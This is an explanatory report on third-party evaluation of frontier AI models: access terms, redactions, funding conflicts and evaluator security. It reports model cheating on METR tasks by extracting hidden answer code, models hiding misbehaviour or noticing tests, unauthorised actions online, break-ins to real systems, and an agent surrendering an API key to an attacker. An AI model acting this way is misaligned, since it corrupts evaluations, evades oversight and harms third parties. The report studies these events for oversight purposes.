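Private evaluators can only partly fill the gap. They could test the released version of a model that CAISI had examined, but they might not get access to the version without safeguards or to experts with access to classified information. A House bill to establish the centre in law would protect its existence, but would not by itself protect its right to publish.

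Public evaluations have not clearly resumed since November. According to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still has the task of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI, but unclassified results are not automatically public. In late November, the page's news section still featured the July report on GLM-5.2. NIST's wider news list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

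FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with CAISSI. Other evaluators may be able to learn from the test, but it does not replace the centre's own findings. The centre also still publishes methods and some findings about Chinese models, so the Associated Press was too sweeping when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But there is no sign that the centre has resumed public reports on American models.

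## How do evaluators get access to unreleased models, and on what terms?

CAISI tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with five large developers. METR and AISI also depend on developers' consent, and their access varies by company and sometimes by model.

### Levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it helps to measure |
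|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product that any customer can buy | What the released model can do with its safeguards on |
| Early version | The model, some days or weeks before release | The same abilities, but in time for a warning |
| Version without safeguards | A copy that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | What somebody could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards |
| Raw reasoning text | The working that the model writes before it answers | Whether the model cheats, hides things or notices that it is in a test |
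| Internal records | Unpublished reports and data, and answers to questions | How the company uses and monitors its AI, and whether its public claims match its data |
| Employee-like access | Internal tools and models, and contact with staff | Whether the company's controls work in practice |

Early access lets evaluators start testing a model before its public release. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, which gave OpenAI some chance to act on the results. But a company can use a new model internally long before selling it, so a test shortly before release may come too late for some of the dangers METR worries about.

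A model with its safeguards on will usually refuse to attack a computer network, so evaluators need a version without them to test whether the attack would succeed.

A model's raw reasoning text, often called its chain of thought, can show why it did something, but developers often hide this text from customers. The text is less informative if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and an evaluator who sees only the model mostly has to rely on the company to say whether it did.

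Internal records let an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its private ones. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, but METR saw only what Anthropic chose to share.

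Employee-like access lets evaluators examine a developer's systems themselves. In March 2026 METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise that it had carried out at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses, which would have been hard to find by reading a description of the systems.

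A developer doesn't have to grant these levels in order. It could, for example, share a model's raw reasoning but withhold the version without safeguards. METR's security rules treat unreleased models, hidden reasoning and versions without safeguards as about equally sensitive, and training methods, release dates and reports of internal incidents as more sensitive.

### One evaluation from contract to publication

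METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on 26 June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR was unusually open about the contract and the trouble it had with the results.

METR worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. It also provided the model's raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier project. METR did not say how many days it had for testing.

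Few people at METR would have known what the model was. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February, every unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on that evaluation can see the model's output. They also make a secret copy of METR's code, so that colleagues can't tell from the code what they are testing.

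METR then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
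| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Good access had not helped much, because the problem was the tasks and the model's behaviour on them.

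METR's own measurement had failed, but it still had to assess the model's risk, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to take the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

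That legal right gives the developer more control over findings that outsiders can't easily check. METR could have measured the time horizon again once the model was public and published the result freely. It could not have done the same with its view of OpenAI's safety practices. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving in internal use, but it knew about those incidents because OpenAI had told it.

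METR's summary came out on the day OpenAI gave the model to a group of "trusted partners", according to the trade magazine Research & Development World. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the whole GPT-5.6 family, is dated 9 July. People who followed METR could therefore read about the cheating almost two weeks earlier.

The process had been much the same for GPT-5 a year earlier. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before publishing. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the cuts from the public version: details of the checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions. The reasoning extracts are probably the greatest loss, since other researchers could have used them to judge whether METR had interpreted the model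 correctly.

### How METR arranged the Frontier Risk Report

METR has good reason to spell out its terms, because in 2024 it had to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the large developers. It had carried out its earlier evaluations under NDA and without enough access to do them properly. METR's staff have also argued that developers' reluctance to give access and share information limits outside testing more than any lack of capacity or expertise at METR.

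METR got better terms in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine AI agents they used internally. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. It covered companies rather than particular models so that METR could repeat it at intervals without waiting for a model release.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each also answered questions about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

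The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits to improve accuracy or add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements, and it was, because a company could keep its own secrets out of the report but could not veto what METR said about the industry.

However, a company could also leave without METR announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth developer started and then dropped out, or whether Amazon, for example, refused to take part, left early or was never invited.

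The other protection let companies remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these redactions only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without any notice in the text, and that it had designed the terms partly to keep good relations with the companies.

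These better terms did not become the norm. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, and OpenAI again had to approve the text. The Frontier Risk Report covered four companies, which may have made it harder for any one of them to claim the right to approve the whole report. OpenAI may also have been more nervous about a report on a product it was about to launch.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, for which all four companies would have to agree again.

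### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic went further in September, when it committed to stronger assessment by independent outsiders. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

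Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

Anthropic's reasoning was that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything. Some information could help criminals, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence for this to work.

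Anthropic may redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR can't overrule these redactions, but it may tell readers that Anthropic has made them. This is a safeguard, because a company that removes too much will look as if it has something to hide.

The arrangement is voluntary, so either side can presumably end it, subject to any agreed notice. Ending it would embarrass Anthropic somewhat after such a public commitment. That may be enough to protect METR's access in normal times, but it is weaker protection if METR is about to report something that would embarrass Anthropic more.

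### What Anthropic removed from the November assessment

METR's largest published piece of work at Anthropic began before any of these announcements. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

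Two and a half people is about a tenth of METR's technical staff. Doing the same work at four developers at once would take about two-fifths of that staff for eleven weeks, so if every developer offered this kind of access, METR could not accept all the offers without giving up other work.

Part of the basis for METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is public. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

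METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A reader with only the published index figures could reasonably infer either a slight acceleration or almost a tripling. METR presumably settled on a figure of about two partly because of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

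METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it. If it had been published, other experts could have said which interpretation they found most convincing, though this probably would not have settled the matter.

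The access was still valuable, as two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

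METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is below two, so the public statement was correct on that measure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

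Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this without internal records. Anthropic also deserves some credit for not redacting the 1.97 figure, which it could presumably have done on the grounds that the figure was non-public.

The November report nevertheless fell short of a standard that one of METR's researchers had set out six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Outside scientists would then have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment on difficult questions.

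Cotra gave several reasons. Developers mostly learn about one another's safety work from what is public, because sharing such details privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies can't contribute much without knowing the facts. Published evidence also helps people tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a company has picked for its leniency.

She accepted that companies would need some redactions to protect intellectual property. But in the November assessment, the trade secrets and the most useful evidence were largely the same thing. If a company has found a way to train models much faster, the details are both the best proof that it is accelerating and what a competitor would want to copy. Publishing them might speed up the whole industry and so increase the danger the report is about. Evaluators are likely to face this problem in every serious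 study of how fast AI is improving itself.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. It accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

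Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show it to a committee in private. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than his first. Anthropic says it worries that competitors will learn something, but they would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that a committee of politicians is less used to guarding trade secrets than METR is. The members would probably also need technical advisers to understand the evidence. Even if Anthropic agrees, other researchers still won't be able to check METR's work.

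### AISI's access

AISI has also tested models without their safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how, in the summer of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately let it use the internet. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, which AISI reported on 4 August.

This case shows a risk of deeper access. Evaluators can learn more from a version without safeguards because nothing stops it from trying an attack, but for the same reason an evaluator's mistake can harm other people. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside evaluation environment let them reach the internet. Developers could cite such accidents as a reason to give outsiders less access.

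In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, and AISI had no way to compel it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Anthropic was choosing among evaluators rather than refusing all outside testing, since METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

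British politicians had already begun to question this system. Five days before Ruberry's article, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. She also asked how confident ministers were that developers tested their models properly before release.

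The government's more recent statements are upbeat. In *USA*, a written parliamentary question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the government stated on 3 December that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. This is compatible with the refusal in September, because AISI can test many of the most capable models and still miss an important one. But the answer did not mention the refusal, so anyone who relied on it alone would not know that there had been an exception.

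### Developers that take no part, and short visits

METR's public record shows that access is uneven. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models, going back to March 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic or both cooperated on twelve of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR did those without any company's involvement.

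None of the fifteen is about a model from Google, Meta or xAI. METR has published time horizons for some of Google's models, and Google and Meta both took part in the Frontier Risk Report, so neither refuses to work with METR. But the public knows much more about how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave before release than about how other companies' models do. Readers might wrongly conclude that only these two companies' models cheat.

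METR's confidentiality rules make it harder to find out why a developer is missing from its evaluations. Staff must not confirm that they lack access to a model, because a few such answers could reveal which models they do have. The rule makes sense for protecting secrets, but it also means that a developer can refuse METR access without METR's staff telling anyone.

Time is often short even when a developer cooperates. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and it had four weeks with GPT-5. For the Frontier Risk Report, it had a four-week window for four companies. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the Hugging Face hack, METR had two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

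Six days can be enough to examine one incident that has already happened. Cotra, who was one of the three, thought that a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. It's much harder to show in a few days that a model lacks some tendency, such as hiding misbehaviour. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It said that if a later model misbehaves less, evaluators can't tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether the model has improved or has learned to avoid detection. To find out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

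Evaluators also need a company's permission to interview its employees, as METR had for its fifteen interviews at Anthropic. Staff can explain which figures are misleading and which experiments failed, while an evaluator who gets only documents may not know what to ask for. But employees may speak less freely if their employer has arranged the interview and can remove what they say from the report.

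### METR's own security

Developers have good reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to, because an evaluator could leak their secrets. To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, checks the background of new staff, and trains them with mock questioning. Its guidance even covers calendar entries that visitors could read on a meeting-room display, and bets on public prediction markets about things that staff may know from their work.

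METR (2026) nevertheless reported two security incidents that year and considered both near misses. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login, so anyone on the internet could reach it for several days. An attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its API key, the code that gives a program access to a developer's models, and the agent handed it over.

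The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations also use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The credits were also free, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The stolen key worked only for public models, but a key for an unreleased model could have let the attacker use it before its developer made it public.

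The second incident, in May, came closer to that. Hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models probed METR's systems, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a route into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but it also held some data from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it to METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen anything private.

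METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, set up alerts for unusual spending and hired a head of security. It also scanned its evaluations for cases in which the AI agents themselves had hacked outsiders, and had found none by the end of August. METR can afford these measures because it has raised $71 million in commitments. A university group or a new nonprofit probably couldn't, which would give a developer a legitimate reason to refuse it access.

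## Do donors and developers influence the findings?

There is no public evidence that a donor or developer has made METR or Epoch AI change a result. But developers control much of the evidence evaluators see, and they help decide which models get examined. Epoch also once published a test and didn't tell readers until six weeks later that OpenAI had paid for it.

### The case against METR

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. A bank can't send away its supervisor, who works for the government, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. METR can't fine Anthropic or order it to stop anything. It can only publish criticism,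 and its staff know Anthropic might not invite them back afterwards.

An evaluator in that position can be biased without lying. Much of METR's evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and a team that hopes to return next year has a reason to choose one that Anthropic can accept. The team might do so without noticing.

Gyges also argues that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Under the rules for financial auditors, having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it applied that standard, and suggests that it pay an accounting firm to review its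 conflicts publicly.

Revocable access is probably the most serious problem and these ties the least serious, the reverse of Gyges's ranking. METR can keep an employee with friends at Anthropic off a review of Anthropic, but no staffing rule can stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

METR told the press that it had about 35 employees. Anthropic has 5,300, or roughly 150 for each person at METR, and Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what Anthropic is doing. The size of METR's team is a good reason to expect it to miss things, but doesn't by itself make the team biased.

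Gyges points out that the free tokens METR accepts are the main product developers sell. Gyges also traces links between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded both the organisation that METR split from in 2023 and a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

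### Donors who own AI shares

Donors with AI shares gain when AI companies do well, so they might prefer evaluators whose reports reassure investors and regulators. They wouldn't have to ask for a particular result, because they could just renew grants to organisations whose work they liked. Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth roughly $2.3 billion into a nonprofit. Even a 1% rise in a stake that size would be worth about $23 million, slightly more than Coefficient's October grant to Epoch.

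Still, it's hard to see how this would work in practice, because one evaluation rarely moves a share price and the couple gave up any personal profit from the stake. Gyges's criticism was aimed at METR, but the argument applies more to Epoch, since Coefficient provides nearly all of Epoch's listed donations and isn't among METR's named donors.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to solve this problem with a common standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. But Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Its check on employment also does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, so an evaluator could meet the standard while hoping to be hired by the company under review.

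Better drafting could close most of those loopholes, but Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't deal with future access. Even an organisation that publishes a list of its donors and its staff's former employers has no way to list an invitation it hopes to receive next year.

Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. People who joined METR because they fear losing control of AI might be too quick to find signs that this is happening. The two biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out. If an evaluator reported that AI was advancing alarmingly fast but that the company it evaluated was managing the risk well, the findings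 would suit both a worried donor and the company.

### The rules that METR and Epoch follow

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in the affected assessment. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. Some similar organisations have less strict rules. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, permits gifts from both groups under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

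Transluce's donors have given up any say over its outputs, and it discloses how much of its money comes from people with a stake in each developer. METR has a smaller conflict of interest because its donors are less connected to the companies it assesses, but it doesn't publish how much each donor gives.

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement. The free tokens are a real benefit, but METR could pay for at least some of its usage from the $71 million donors have promised. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because donations can't replace the access that Anthropic provides. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with equipment that Anthropic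 supplied.

Epoch AI accepts contracts from developers. It considers six questions before it accepts a partner, including whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes and whether the partner will make important decisions about AI. The second of these draws Epoch towards the largest developers.

Epoch owns AI and semiconductor shares but doesn't name them on its funding page, which is a separate problem. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so a broad fund could now include them. An organisation that invested in such a fund would technically fail Anthropic's test, although it would gain very little from a result that favoured Anthropic.

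### Criticism that METR has published

METR's best defence is that it has published findings unfavourable to developers. Its harshest review concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

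METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. METR reviewed those too, but it published both reviews and told readers to start with the original, so they can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

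In its November review of the August risk report, METR also disagreed with Anthropic, which had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. METR found that this understated the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, concluding that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. She was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

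These examples show that METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but not how much criticism readers are missing. Suppose an evaluator found ten serious problems but published only seven to keep its access. Readers would see seven frank criticisms and might reasonably conclude that the evaluator was fearless.

The need for permission to publish makes the examples weaker still, because if a company can veto reviews, only those it is willing to tolerate will appear. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing. METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology after feedback from Anthropic, but did not change its conclusions.

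In both of its critical reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research, METR also accepted the company's most important conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was low, though it criticised the reasoning or the wording. METR may well have been right. Rejecting such a conclusion while the company was preparing to sell the model would test METR's independence much more.

It's also unclear how unwelcome the November finding was. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and a buyer of those shares might be pleased that the company's technology was improving twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz considered the finding consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. Anthropic had told investors that week that it might "imminently meet" its threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected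 from future models.

The way METR's staff changed their minds is better evidence of its honesty. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR also disclosed that not everyone on its team agreed with the estimate of a twofold speed-up. An organisation that only wanted to confirm its own views or appear united would not have done either.

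But Anthropic had supplied the evidence that changed their minds. Brinsa reports that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It relied even more on the company when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It based that assessment mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, along with background information on trends and earlier models (METR, 2026). METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could then edit the text.

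An honest evaluator could still reach the wrong conclusion under those conditions if the company left out an unfavourable result. Gyges's argument about friendship has little to do with this problem, because an evaluator who disliked everyone at Anthropic would have to work from the same 212 scores.

### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

The clearest example of a developer's money affecting a measurement is FrontierMath, a test of about 300 original mathematics problems that Epoch announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so that developers could not train on them, but it did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned the test and could see most of the problems and solutions.

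OpenAI presented its new model o3 on 20 December and said it had scored about 25%. On the same day Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. A doctoral student at Stanford then reported that six major contributors had not known about OpenAI's special access, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

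Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, admitted Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

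Later that month Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had trained on the problems it had seen if a model did much better on them than on those 50.

Fifty problems can reveal only a large discrepancy, however. For a model with a true success rate of 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is:

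√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

Such a model could easily score between 13% and 37% by luck alone. Epoch could catch a developer whose model had memorised most of the solutions, but not one whose model had gained a few points from training on similar problems.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored only about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI had cheated in December, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably allowed its model more computing time, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But for four months the public had only OpenAI's figure, from a test that OpenAI had paid for.

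Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The arrangement was unfair even if it didn't, because OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could study the problems to see where its models failed. The secrecy also hurt Epoch, which might have avoided most of the criticism by naming its client in November.

The case also shows a limit to editorial independence, because Epoch could write what it liked about the models' scores but had agreed not to disclose who had paid for the test. Its current disclosure promise addresses that failure. In 2025 Epoch added a harder set of about 50 problems, again funded by OpenAI, and withheld about 20 of them from OpenAI.

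OpenAI was still a client of Epoch in 2026. Epoch publicly lists the contracts, which cover an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems, so readers are much better informed than they were in 2024. But OpenAI is paying for quality checks on a benchmark that ranks its own models, and correcting or removing faulty problems can change every model's score. Google DeepMind, whose AI mathematician Epoch tested on FrontierMath the same year, has good reason to want to know how Epoch decides which problems are faulty.

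### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have run an experiment on who should pay environmental auditors, though nobody has run one on AI evaluators. The experiment took place in Gujarat, India, where many factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a customer.

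In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The regulator randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories still chose and paid their own auditors.

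Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The engineers found that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories assigned to them reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement cannot be due only to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

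That result supports part of Gyges's argument by showing that an examiner's good character is not enough when the party being examined can dismiss them. But METR takes no fee from developers and has other income, so it would survive if Anthropic dropped it, whereas a Gujarati auditor might not have survived losing enough customers. Epoch's contracts to evaluate models for Google DeepMind and xAI are closer to the Gujarati audits, because each company chose and paid its examiner.

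The Gujarat figures are a poor guide to how often AI evaluators report false results. Auditors there were paid so little that some could hardly have afforded to do the measurements properly, and the regulator rarely checked their work. METR and Epoch publish their methods, and outsiders regularly repeat some of their tests on released models, so false results on the scale found in Gujarat are very unlikely for those models. Nobody can do an equivalent check on an unreleased model or a company's private records.

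The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. Removing the fee while still letting the company choose its examiner, which is roughly METR's situation, might achieve much of the benefit or very little.

If developers' risk reports repeatedly gave figures just below the levels at which new obligations apply, outsiders would have the same reason for suspicion as the economists had in Gujarat. METR's figure for one of Anthropic's main indicators was 1.97, just below two, though a single figure like that proves nothing.

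### Drug trials paid for by their makers

Medicine has much more data, though less of it comes from experiments. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in an updated review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

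Some of that difference may be innocent, since companies might pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work. The reviewers could not rule this out because they could not assign sponsors at random. The usual measures of quality did not explain the gap, which is the more useful finding for AI. Sponsored trials were about as well designed as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment.

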